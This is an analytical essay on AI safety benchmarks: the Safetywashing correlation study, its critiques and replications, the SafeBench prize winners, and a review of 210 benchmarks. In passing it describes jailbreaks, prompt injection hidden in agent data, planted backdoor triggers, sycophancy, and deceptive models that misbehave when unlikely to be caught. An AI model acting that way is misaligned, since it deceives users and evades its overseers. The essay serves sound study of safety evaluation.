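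Convenience partly explains which benchmarks were taken up. MMLU has one format and needs no training, while ETHICS has several formats and used fine-tuning as its standard procedure. Jiminy Cricket was much more demanding. Each method was run on 25 games from five starting points, for a total of 125 experiments, and CALM trained for 15,000 steps in each. The benchmark also combined language with reinforcement learning, and CAIS later warned that this kind of mixture would leave a benchmark with few users. WMDP copied MMLU's format. MATH fits this explanation poorly, because the companies adopted it even though scoring it required elaborate rules about how to write fractions and expressions.

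The accuracy of a benchmark's questions seems to have mattered less to its uptake than one might hope. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in several widely used benchmarks, from 2 per cent of the mathematics questions in MMLU to 42 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

Better scores were also harder to interpret on safety benchmarks. A model that does well on ETHICS knows more about morality but may behave no better, and a low immorality score in Jiminy Cricket may reflect incompetence. WMDP was clearer because researchers had to lower one score while holding another steady, and both scores came from familiar tests. It also gave researchers something to build. Röttger and colleagues found that 112 of the 144 datasets they reviewed were only for evaluation, and that there was much more work on measuring safety than on improving it. Later work on WMDP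 fits the CAIS guide's advice that designers publish a method for others to beat.

These causes are hard to separate with so few benchmarks. WMDP also came out in 2024, when many more people were working on language-model safety than in 2020, so timing may explain part of its success. Hendrycks's group continued to make both kinds of test, with MASK for honesty and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge.

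Access to models affected who could do the research more than whether it got done. A researcher can run MMLU on a company's model by sending it questions over the internet, but unlearning requires access to the model's parameters. Academics therefore worked on WMDP with small open-weight models such as Zephyr-7B, and only the companies can apply a method to their own leading systems. Filtering has to happen before or during the original training, which only a few companies can afford for the largest models.

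## The 2024 test of whether safety benchmarks measure more than general ability

Hendrycks and his colleagues saw in 2020 that larger language models tended to do better on ETHICS, so a company could improve its score just by training a bigger model, which it was going to do anyway. In 2024 CAIS checked how far this was also true of other safety benchmarks, including several of its own. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The title is their term for presenting gains in general capabilities as gains in safety. They concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capabilities.

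### One number for general ability

The main analysis used 26 chat models, which are language models trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. All were publicly downloadable, and they ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Falcon model with 180 billion. Ren and colleagues collected the models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and GSM8K, in a 26-by-12 table B, where B(i,j) is the score of model i on benchmark j.

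Scores are more spread out on some benchmarks than on others. To put them on the same scale, the researchers subtracted each column's average and divided by its standard deviation. They then found the first principal component, which is the set of twelve weights w(j), with squares adding up to one, that makes the weighted totals differ as much as possible from model to model. The weighted total is the model's capabilities score:

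capabilities score of model i = Σⱼ w(j) × B(i,j).

If the twelve weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score √12, or about 3.5. The actual scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The component explained 70.8 per cent of the variance. Models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on most of the others, so a single number is a fair summary of a model's results.

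The last step is to rank the models by capabilities score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and to compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If there are n models, no ties, and a difference of d(i) between model i's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ d(i)² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Ren and colleagues write this as 80 per cent and call it the benchmark's capabilities correlation. They reversed safety scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

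Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 per cent. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average.

### Which benchmarks followed general ability

The table gives the correlations for some of the benchmarks. The last column gives them for 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

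| Benchmark | What a high score means | Chat models (%) | Base models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long passages | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| ETHICS | recognises common moral judgements | 82.2 | 70.3 |
| ANLI | copes with trick questions about pairs of sentences | 81.5 | 74.5 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 | 69.7 |
| MT-Bench | gives conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7 | 64.2 |
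| GPQA | answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoids American stereotypes | 28.5 | −31.6 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts meant to defeat its refusals | −31.4 | −79.2 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | does not guess from stereotypes | −37.3 | 30.8 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harm in text games | −49.9 | −48.3 |
| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8 | −65.6 |
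| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5 | −92.5 |

ETHICS correlated with the capabilities score about as strongly as MMLU (83.2 per cent) and much more strongly than MATH (61.5 per cent), even though MMLU and MATH had helped to define that score and ETHICS had not. This is awkward for the makers of ETHICS. But its five parts differed a good deal. The correlation was 75.0 per cent for judgements of wellbeing and only 38.8 per cent for duties, which is low by the paper's own standard. The overall ETHICS score, the kind of single number that CAIS recommends, doesn't show this difference.

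Ren and colleagues argue that intuition is a poor guide to these correlations. For most areas they give plausible arguments on both sides. For example, one could argue that adversarial robustness has little to do with general ability, because people who resist poison are not cleverer than others, or that the two are related, because a superintelligent system would never fall for a trick image. They conclude that alignment theory, by which they mean using such arguments to choose research topics, is "a counterproductive paradigm".

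That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, since nobody was asked to predict the correlations before seeing them. The closest thing to a prediction is Hendrycks and Woodside's advice from 2022, which was fairly accurate. They warned that truthfulness was tied to capability and that people prefer answers from smarter models. The results for TruthfulQA and MT-Bench supported both points. However, they also recommended work on wellbeing as a safer choice, and scores on the wellbeing part of ETHICS turned out to correlate closely with general ability.

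### Knowing what is right and doing it

Ren and colleagues suggest that the ethics results differ depending on whether a benchmark measures knowledge or propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises which actions people consider wrong. But on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure propensities, they behaved worse in the games and were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

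Three benchmarks are weak support for a rule, and the paper warns against relying on the distinction without measuring. TruthfulQA, for example, is meant to catch a tendency to repeat popular falsehoods, which sounds like a propensity, but its correlation is almost the same as that of ETHICS. The MACHIAVELLI result also calls for caution because models' scores on it varied little.

Some later evidence fits the distinction. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate honesty from accuracy by putting models under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous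 answers. This is a rougher measure than the 2024 study's capabilities score, which combined twelve benchmarks. In that study, results from the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, had a correlation of just 62.1 per cent with the score.

### Two measures of calibration

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the actual outcomes. Another measure, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. Lower scores are better on both, so Ren and colleagues reversed them before computing correlations. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy on MMLU, while the correlation for the RMS error was only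 20.1 per cent.

The reason is that the Brier score contains a second quantity. If c is the model's confidence in its answer and p(c) is how often it is right at that level of confidence, the squared error splits into two parts:

average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c) × (1 − p(c)).

The first part is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second, called refinement, becomes small when the model is nearly always right. Suppose model A gives every answer 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time. Its calibration is perfect, so its total is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Model B gives every answer 99 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time. It is overconfident by nine points, but its total is 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.098. Model B gets the better (lower) Brier score because it is right more often.

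Researchers can still use the Brier score to compare two calibration methods on the same model, since accuracy hardly changes, but it misleads when they compare different models. For benchmark designers, this is the paper's most useful result because it gives the cause of the correlation and a way to remove it. The RMS error still depends partly on accuracy, though. Its correlation was 47.9 per cent on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, so the paper seems to understate the effect of dataset choice when it says that the choice mattered little.

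### Attacks and hazardous knowledge

Tests of adversarial robustness gave sharply different results. ANLI consists of questions that people wrote to fool the best models of around 2019, and later models got better at them as their general ability improved. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to questions from GLUE. Its correlation with the capabilities score was 65.5 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent for the unaltered questions, so the attacks had not made it a test of anything new. In image recognition, ImageNet-A had a correlation of 97.9 per cent with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Taori's group had similarly found in 2020 that small gains on ImageNet came with large gains on ImageNet-A.

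The results were different for jailbreaks, which the study tested with human-written prompts, prompts refined by an attacking language model, and strings of characters optimised by a program. For chat models, all three correlations with general ability were between −28 and −43 per cent. An attack computed separately for each image classifier gave a correlation of −41.8 per cent among classifiers trained to resist such attacks.

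Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed tests are more open to safetywashing than attacks that adapt to the model. That fits the image results, but the three sets of jailbreaks were developed on some models and reused on others, rather than adapted to each one. A simpler explanation for language models is that they score well on ANLI by answering correctly, which general ability helps with, but score well on a jailbreak test by refusing to do something they are able to do.

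WMDP had the most negative correlations, between −81 and −88 per cent for its three subjects, as expected of a knowledge test with the scoring reversed. In a sense it measures general ability as faithfully as ETHICS does, but the sign matters for incentives. A company that scales up its models will get worse WMDP scores unless it specifically addresses hazardous knowledge. But making a model less capable overall also improves its WMDP score, so unlearning researchers check its MMLU score too.

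### What this means for drawing effort to safety

CAIS's strategy assumes that people who compete on a safety benchmark will do safety work they would not otherwise have done. If scale alone raises the score, the company with the most computing power can win without doing any such work, and an academic with a clever safety method may not appear on the leaderboard. Ren and colleagues also correlated safety scores with the amount of computation used in training, for the 21 chat models where they could estimate it. The correlation was 81.6 per cent for ETHICS and 83.1 per cent for TruthfulQA.

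The companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), draws on this to advise safety researchers to leave problems that shrink with scale to the people who are scaling models up, and to work on those that will persist. The title refers to an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that methods that can exploit growing computing power tend to overtake those built on human ingenuity. The post adds that there may be little computing power to spare for safety if AI systems come to automate AI research, so it would be a mistake to use it for goals that amount to making models smarter.

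The advice covers only benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise, which the post calls "hill-climbing" benchmarks. It does not apply to diagnostic tests, which show whether a model has reached some threshold of capability. Scores on a diagnostic test for dangerous skills should rise with general ability if the danger does.

A benchmark that correlates with general ability could stay useful if researchers agreed to compare safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last, citing corruption robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich had introduced a relative error that subtracted a model's mistakes on clean photographs, but later work, including the CLIP paper, moved towards tests more closely tied to general accuracy. Google reported results on the unambiguous questions in BBQ as a safety measure for its Gemma models, although BBQ included those questions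 only as a control and scores on them have a capabilities correlation of 76.8 per cent.

The norm has held in other fields. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that anomaly detection researchers usually compare methods on a fixed model, and the unlearning literature mostly does too. Academics in these fields are comparing methods, but companies compare finished products, and a customer or regulator comparing two products can't hold the model fixed. It is therefore reasonable to want the control built into the score itself, as it is with RMS calibration error.

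The 2024 study leaves out anomaly detection, which the paper says lacks well-established benchmarks. That claim is odd, because Hendrycks had set the field's baseline and co-authored the OpenOOD benchmark.

### What a correlation across models can show

Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation is not evidence that a benchmark is good. Random scores would also have a correlation near zero with the capabilities score. The test can only rule out benchmarks, and researchers still have to show that the ones that pass measure something that matters.

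A high correlation is also less informative than it looks, because a rank correlation ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose five models, in order of capability, score 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 per cent on a safety test. The correlation is 100 per cent, but the best model still fails 86 per cent of the items, and at that rate scaling up models will not fix the problem soon. In a comment on the companion post, nostalgebraist similarly argued that the risk of safetywashing depends on whether the score rises a lot with capability, and that the variance of the scores across models would show this more clearly. In reply, adamk agreed that a benchmark on which scores barely differ is less open to abuse, even if its correlation is high.

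The level matters because a property can improve with scale and still be too poor when people start to depend on it. Ren and colleagues would presumably answer that their advice concerns where an extra researcher does most good, and that an academic adds little to reducing false statements because companies already have strong commercial reasons to do it. That seems right for factual errors, but it's less convincing for a property that improves only slowly with scale and that no customer is paying for.

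Another commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations reflect the models' history more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. If companies began removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation would move from negative towards positive. Someone could also make a benchmark look independent of capability by selecting which models to include.

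The study's own figures support this objection. Among base models, the correlation between general ability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −79.2 per cent, so more capable models tended to comply more often. Among chat models, many of which had been trained to refuse, the correlation was −31.4 per cent, although the jailbreaks were the same. For two of the bias tests, the correlation with general ability changed sign between base and chat models.

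In reply, adamk accepted that the correlations depend on the choice of models and may not last, and said they work best for models trained in similar ways. The post notes that TruthfulQA had been less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and predicts the same change for sycophancy. It also says the ideal safety technique would tie a safety property to capability, so that later models become safer as they become more capable. Successful safety research would then produce high correlations. A correlation of 80 per cent therefore cannot show on its own whether a benchmark is really a test of knowledge or somebody has already found a training method that works.

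The data are also too imprecise to support a sharp cutoff at 40 per cent. Even if the 26 models were independent, an observed correlation of 30 per cent would be compatible with true values from roughly −10 to 60 per cent. Eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen1.5, so they are not independent, and the paper's tables give no margins of error. The high correlations are probably still reliable.

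### Supervising systems that outperform their supervisors

The filter mattered most for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two common datasets in this research, correlate strongly with general ability, so Ren and colleagues concluded that many methods of scalable oversight "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement".

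This confuses GPQA's questions with the experiment they were written for. The questions are hard so that researchers can study how human experts might get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do. In such an experiment, a non-expert supervisor might answer 35 per cent of the questions correctly alone and 55 per cent after hearing two models argue about the answer. The result of interest is the supervisor's 20-point gain. The 2024 study measured how often each model answers correctly by itself, which will rise with capability whether or not supervision improves. A model that knows more could be harder to supervise, because it could argue better for a wrong answer.

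Ren and colleagues reply that existing oversight evaluations do not isolate a separate safety property, and that researchers increasingly use the term "oversight" for methods that simply improve performance in mathematics. This criticism of the evaluations has some force. People who report GPQA accuracy as progress in oversight are safetywashing. But the remedy would be a benchmark that measures the supervisor's gain while holding the supervisor and the model fixed. The companion post acknowledges that a high correlation with general ability may just mean that a benchmark fails to capture its intended property. By that reasoning, the correlation test can discredit a benchmark, but it cannot show that the underlying problem will go away.

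### Later tests and uses of the measure

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent replication in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure and checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked models alike. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often did not. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly correlated with capability benchmarks than with others that shared their label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse.

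Desai and colleagues also looked at answers to individual questions. They compared a statistical model that gave each language model a single ability score across two benchmarks with one that gave it a separate score for each. When one benchmark measured ethics and the other capability, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.012 in AUROC, the same as for two capability benchmarks. This is good support for the 2024 result on ethics, because it comes from different researchers, models and methods. The main patterns also held when they separated models released before October 2024 from later ones, which partly answers the worry that the correlations would soon be out of date.

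They found that benchmarks that use a language model to grade answers resembled one another more than benchmarks that share a concept did. A safety test might therefore have a low correlation with multiple-choice capability tests partly because of how researchers score it. This cannot fully explain the 2024 results, since a language model also grades MT-Bench, which had one of the high correlations.

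*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small sample can mislead. They tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of these, R-Judge, has a model read records of what agents did and say whether each is unsafe. The share of harmless records a model correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with its MMLU score across the first nine models, but 0.16 across twenty. Two of the benchmarks also appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but this pattern disappeared with eighteen.

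The choice of metric mattered as much as it had for calibration. R-Judge's official metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and it had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. F1 is also seriously flawed, because a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69. It catches every unsafe record and 52.7 per cent of its alarms are correct, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527. Five of the 21 models scored below 0.69, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

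Some researchers have used the 2024 results to choose their tests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the code and data to compare nine measures it labels "safetywashing-proof", including MACHIAVELLI, sycophancy, three kinds of jailbreak and the RMS calibration error. The jailbreak measures agreed closely with one another, but many of the other correlations among the nine were very low. The measures may capture separate properties, or some may be mostly noise. Finding out would require repeating the tests.

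The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) rules out research that improves safety only by improving general capabilities, according to its *AI Safety Research* page. Its public dashboard, described in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, rates leading models on tests that include MASK, MACHIAVELLI, jailbreaks of AI agents and overconfidence on hard academic questions. These are mostly the kinds of test that had low or negative correlations with general capabilities in the 2024 study. The dashboard averages the results into one safety score per model. If the tests agree as little as the nine measures did, a model's rank depends heavily on which tests CAIS chose to include.

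## The SafeBench prizes and the growth in safety benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

The 2022 competition for benchmark ideas collapsed before anyone won. In March 2024 CAIS opened a second one, SafeBench, with $250,000 from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Entries closed in February 2025, and CAIS announced eight winners that April. By then researchers were producing many safety benchmarks anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the prizes added anything, or whether more benchmarks meant more work on making AI safer.

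### The competition and its winners

SafeBench accepted benchmarks for robustness, monitoring, alignment and "safety applications", which roughly match the four problems in the 2021 paper. Entrants had to submit a paper or a thorough write-up with source code, whereas in 2022 a description of an idea had been enough. Their benchmarks had to separate safety clearly from general capabilities. They also had to publish their code and data, though CAIS would consider exceptions for dangerous subjects.

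According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the competition attracted nearly one hundred submissions. The judges were Hendrycks, Zico Kolter, Mark Greaves and Bo Li. They considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate.

| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | whether a model can solve 40 professional-level hacking puzzles |
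| AgentDojo | $50,000 | whether an AI agent can do everyday tasks without obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data it reads |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | how well eight kinds of attack can plant a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | whether an AI agent can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | whether jailbreaks written for text models also work on models that accept images |
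| Poser | $20,000 | whether a detector can spot a deceptive model from its internal activity alone |
| SAD | $20,000 | what a model knows about itself and its situation, including whether someone is testing it |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | whether a model can find and correct mistakes in biology laboratory protocols |

Poser comes closest to the test of planted hidden behaviour that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2021. It consists of 324 pairs of models that choose actions in role-play scenarios. One model in each pair always behaves well, and the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught.

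### What the prizes could have caused

Any benchmark released after 25 March 2024 could win, even if work on it had started long before. Poser was online by May, at most ten weeks after the competition opened. Training several hundred models and writing up the results in that time is possible, but the project was more likely already under way. Cybench followed in August, and AgentDojo and SAD appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, so at least four of the eight winners were public before the deadline.

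Some of the winning benchmarks had attracted users or interest without the prize. When the Center for AI Safety announced the awards, it noted that two government institutes and Anthropic had already used Cybench. Invariant Labs, which developed AgentDojo with ETH Zurich, wrote that the benchmark had attracted a lot of interest since its release.

Publication dates do not show when a project began, and a team might have finished its code more carefully because a prize was on offer. But the money was small compared with the cost of the work. Spread over a hundred entries, $250,000 comes to $2,500 each, while WMDP alone had cost more than $200,000 to build. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes Cybench as a collaboration between two Stanford research centres. Cybench lists 27 contributors, so an equal split of its prize would give each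 about $1,850. The prize could have mattered more to Igor Ivanov, who made BioLP-bench alone.

CAIS had hoped in 2022 that prizes would bring in outsiders. At least two of the winning teams included people who had already worked on benchmarks. Owain Evans, who worked on SAD, had co-written TruthfulQA, and Percy Liang, who worked on Cybench, had helped lead the Stanford test suite that adopted MATH. The winners therefore look more like existing researchers being rewarded than newcomers drawn in by the prizes. The roughly ninety unsuccessful entries would be better evidence, since newcomers are less likely to win, but assessing them would require knowing who submitted them and what else those people were working on.

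### More tests than remedies

Four of the winners, Cybench, CVE-Bench, BioLP-bench and SAD, measure abilities that could make a model more dangerous. A researcher who competes for the top score on CVE-Bench will build a better hacking program. In the terms of the 2024 post on safetywashing, these are diagnostic tests, and their value is in alerting people to a model's dangers before its release. The judges asked how beneficial progress on each benchmark would be, a question that suits these tests poorly.

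The other four give safety researchers something to improve. Someone can build an agent that resists AgentDojo's hidden instructions, or a better detector for Poser, and a higher score means a better safeguard. The strategy of 2021 and 2022 focused mostly on this kind of benchmark. Both kinds are useful, but a prize for a diagnostic test rewards work that reveals a danger, and others still have to find a remedy.

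The same imbalance appears in the wider literature. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, published between June 2018 and December 2024, only 32 were for purposes other than evaluation. Dataset counts are an imperfect measure of effort because people who invent safety methods often reuse existing datasets. WMDP, for example, counts as one dataset no matter how many unlearning methods researchers try on it. It would be better to compare the number of papers that propose methods with the number that propose tests.

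*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews a larger collection of 210 safety benchmarks. About half date from 2024 or 2025, and the oldest is from 2017. That fits the impression of rapid growth, but subtracting the 144 datasets found by Röttger's group from the 210 would not give the number of new benchmarks, because the two reviews differ in scope and method. Röttger's group looked for open text datasets, while Yu's group included tests of image models and self-driving cars and took a sample instead of trying to find every benchmark.

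As safety benchmarks multiplied, people began to ask which ones were still missing. A forum post, *Which AI Safety Benchmark Do We Need Most in 2025?*, scores the need for a new benchmark for each risk by multiplying the risk's probability, its severity, and how far existing tests fall short of full coverage on a ten-point scale. Autonomous weapons, for example, have a probability of 0.8, a severity of 20 and a coverage of 3, which gives a score of 0.8 × 20 × (10 − 3), or 112. The highest score, 225, is for the tendency of social media to show people only news they agree with, for which the post lists no existing test.

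The method is at least explicit, but most of the result depends on guesses. The post scores WMDP eight out of ten for covering weapons of mass destruction, which is generous for a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to making them. It scores coverage of the concentration of power in a few companies at zero and calls that risk "unassessable". Under the formula, that risk becomes an urgent reason to build a benchmark. A risk that no benchmark can measure may need research or regulation instead, but the formula cannot recommend either.

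### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

Yu and colleagues defined AI safety broadly, as work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so their collection includes tests of bias and privacy as well as jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge. For each benchmark they recorded the type of risk it covers, how it scores results and how it connects those results to harm outside the test. They sorted the risks by whether testers are looking for them and whether anyone understands them, using a scheme named after Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary who spoke of "known unknowns".

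| Group | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | risks that testers look for and already understand, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks | 170 |
| Known unknowns | risks that testers expect but do not yet understand, such as new kinds of jailbreak | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | problems that researchers understand but safety testers overlook | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | failures that nobody expected | 2 |

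The largest group contains 170 benchmarks, 81 per cent of the total. Yu and colleagues regard this as a serious imbalance, because a model trained to pass tests for expected risks may still fail in unexpected ways. But a high share is hard to avoid, since a fixed set of items can only cover failures that somebody has already thought of. Searches, in which people or programs vary their attacks until something goes wrong, are better at finding new failures. Those failures can then be used as benchmark items.

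Yu and colleagues report that 166 of the benchmarks they reviewed, or 79 per cent, score models mainly by the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those, including MACHIAVELLI, give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 mostly rely on their makers' judgement or a language model's, or give no reason. Four of the SafeBench winners in the review, Cybench, AgentDojo, BackdoorLLM and JailBreakV, do not distinguish levels of severity.

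Most benchmark makers acknowledge that their results are uncertain, but usually in a general warning. Only 34 per cent of the benchmarks come with an explicit statement of the risks they leave out. Sixty-eight per cent test a model with single questions, although people often use AI systems in long conversations or for tasks with many steps.

The exact percentages deserve little weight, although their problems don't undermine the finding that few benchmarks measure severity. One researcher coded each benchmark and a second checked the codes, which is a weaker safeguard than having two people code them independently. UNQOVER, a test of stereotyping, is listed twice, as a conference paper and as a preprint, and the two entries have different codes in three of the nine columns. The 79 per cent leaves 44 benchmarks, but far more than 44 lack a clear "yes" in the pass-or-fail column, so the figure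 also seems to include benchmarks marked as only partly pass-or-fail.

### What became of distribution shift and anomaly detection

Two of the five "unknown knowns" concern the two problems with which Hendrycks's benchmark work began. CARNOVEL deals with distribution shift, testing whether self-driving systems can recognise and recover from scenes unlike those in their training data, and the other is a paper on out-of-distribution detection. Yu and colleagues write that knowledge of such problems rarely passes from robustness research into safety evaluation, and they recommend that benchmark designers treat distribution shift as a safety problem instead of a mere loss of performance.

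The other three have less in common. AdvGLUE, a set of altered language questions, was one of the tests whose scores mostly tracked general ability in the 2024 correlation study. LMMs-Eval deals with test questions that have leaked into training data. The fifth is not really a benchmark but a paper on children's rights in an age of mass data collection.

The review itself also contains more than five relevant tests. Robo3D, which tests whether three-dimensional vision systems can handle corrupted sensor data, closely resembles ImageNet-C, yet Yu and colleagues put it among the known knowns. They did the same with GeoNet, which tests whether image models trained in one part of the world work in another. Their search terms did not include robustness or distribution shift, so they would have missed many papers on these topics. OpenOOD shows that research on anomaly detection continued.

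The review does suggest that people who call their work AI safety now seldom mean these problems, and the SafeBench results suggest the same. CAIS defined robustness for the competition as reliability both against adversaries and in highly unusual situations, and robustness was the most popular category. But the winners that test a system's resistance, AgentDojo, BackdoorLLM and JailBreakV, all involve an attacker. None of the eight winners tests how a model behaves in an unfamiliar situation when nobody is attacking it.

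This result casts some doubt on the strategy of using benchmarks to keep attention on neglected problems. ImageNet-C and the softmax baseline created lasting research communities, but those communities did not bring their problems into the next generation of safety tests. This may be partly because language models train on such varied text that it is hard to say what would be unfamiliar to them, which makes a new test harder to design. Unfamiliar inputs still matter, however, because an AI agent trained on practice websites has to work on real ones.

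### One simple score or a measure of risk

Yu and colleagues want benchmark designers to borrow methods from safety engineering, where risk depends on how likely and how severe a harm is. CAIS had advised designers to produce one familiar number, leave the test unchanged and avoid human scoring. Some of the new recommendations fit this advice. Designers can report a margin of error with a single score and add a paragraph on what the test leaves out, and they have little excuse for omitting either because both take so little effort.

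The conflict begins when the score is supposed to express risk. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, which measures how often models refuse harmful requests. A benchmark may contain as many prompts about self-harm as about sexual content, but users do not ask about them equally often. The researchers therefore took the frequency of each subject from WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to chatbots, and calculated

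calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries on that subject.

Two of the models in their data show what a difference this can make.

| Subject | Share of real queries (%) | Claude 3 Opus refuses (%) | Llama 3 8B refuses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05 | 97.8 | 90.0 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14 | 91.0 | 82.2 |
| Sexual content | 5.93 | 68.8 | 80.2 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79 | 82.8 | 79.3 |

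Claude 3 Opus is slightly safer than Llama by a plain average of the four refusal rates, at 85.1 per cent against 82.9. Weighting the rates by how common each subject is in real queries reverses the order. Opus would then give an unsafe answer to about 200 queries in 10,000 and Llama to about 137, because sexual content is by far the most common subject and Opus refuses fewer requests for it. Yu and colleagues say that their calculation preserves the ranking of models, but this is true only within one subject.

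Weighting failures by severity can reverse the ranking again. Llama fails on self-harm more than four times as often as Opus, and most people would consider such a failure worse than an explicit story. If one self-harm failure counts about 160 times as much as any other failure, the two models tie, and with a larger weight Opus is ahead. Whether 160 is too high or too low is a value judgement that the data can't settle. Using the plain average is also a value judgement, though a less visible one, because it treats the four subjects as equally important.

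The calculation also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts on the same subject, even though real requests may be much milder. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat may not represent ordinary users and offer the figures as an illustration.

They take the idea further by estimating what a chatbot's copyright violations might cost a company. They start from GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate of 0.6 per cent on copyright requests in HarmBench, the CAIS test of refusals. They assume that 1 per cent of queries are jailbreak attempts, that 0.2 per cent of violations lead to a lawsuit, and that the service handles 3.65 million queries a year. A typical award in an American copyright case was $31,591, so the expected cost per year is

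0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,650,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000.

Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten and estimate a cost of about $10,000. But awards varied so much that the cost would be about $150 with their low figure of $345 and about $1.3 million with their high figure of $2.9 million. Halving the model's failure rate would halve the estimate, but that change is tiny compared with the uncertainty about awards. Only one of the five factors comes from the benchmark. The estimate might help a company decide how much to spend on lawyers, but it would be a poor way to compare safety methods.

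A designer who follows CAIS loses information about how much harm a score represents. Two models can have the same number of failures even if one produced insults and the other produced instructions for a weapon. Following Yu and colleagues makes a benchmark less clear, and so less attractive to compete on, because researchers may argue about the weights and a new estimate of what users ask can change an existing ranking even when the models are the same.

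Severity scales need care. In Jiminy Cricket's scoring, three attempted thefts counted as much as a murder. Yu and colleagues ask designers to say whether the steps on such a scale are equal or whether the top one represents a catastrophe. If nobody can justify the numbers, it is better to report serious failures separately than to add them to minor ones.

Higher standards also take more work to meet. Yu and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist of 37 items and applied it to AIR 2024, which they consider strong in several respects. It fully met 7, partly met 15 and failed 15. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) uses 46 criteria to score 24 benchmarks. Some items on Yu's list, such as consulting the people a harm affects and revising the test as risks change, directly contradict the CAIS advice. A large organisation may be able to do all this, but a graduate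 student probably can't, and the strategy depended on benchmarks that small academic teams could make and use.

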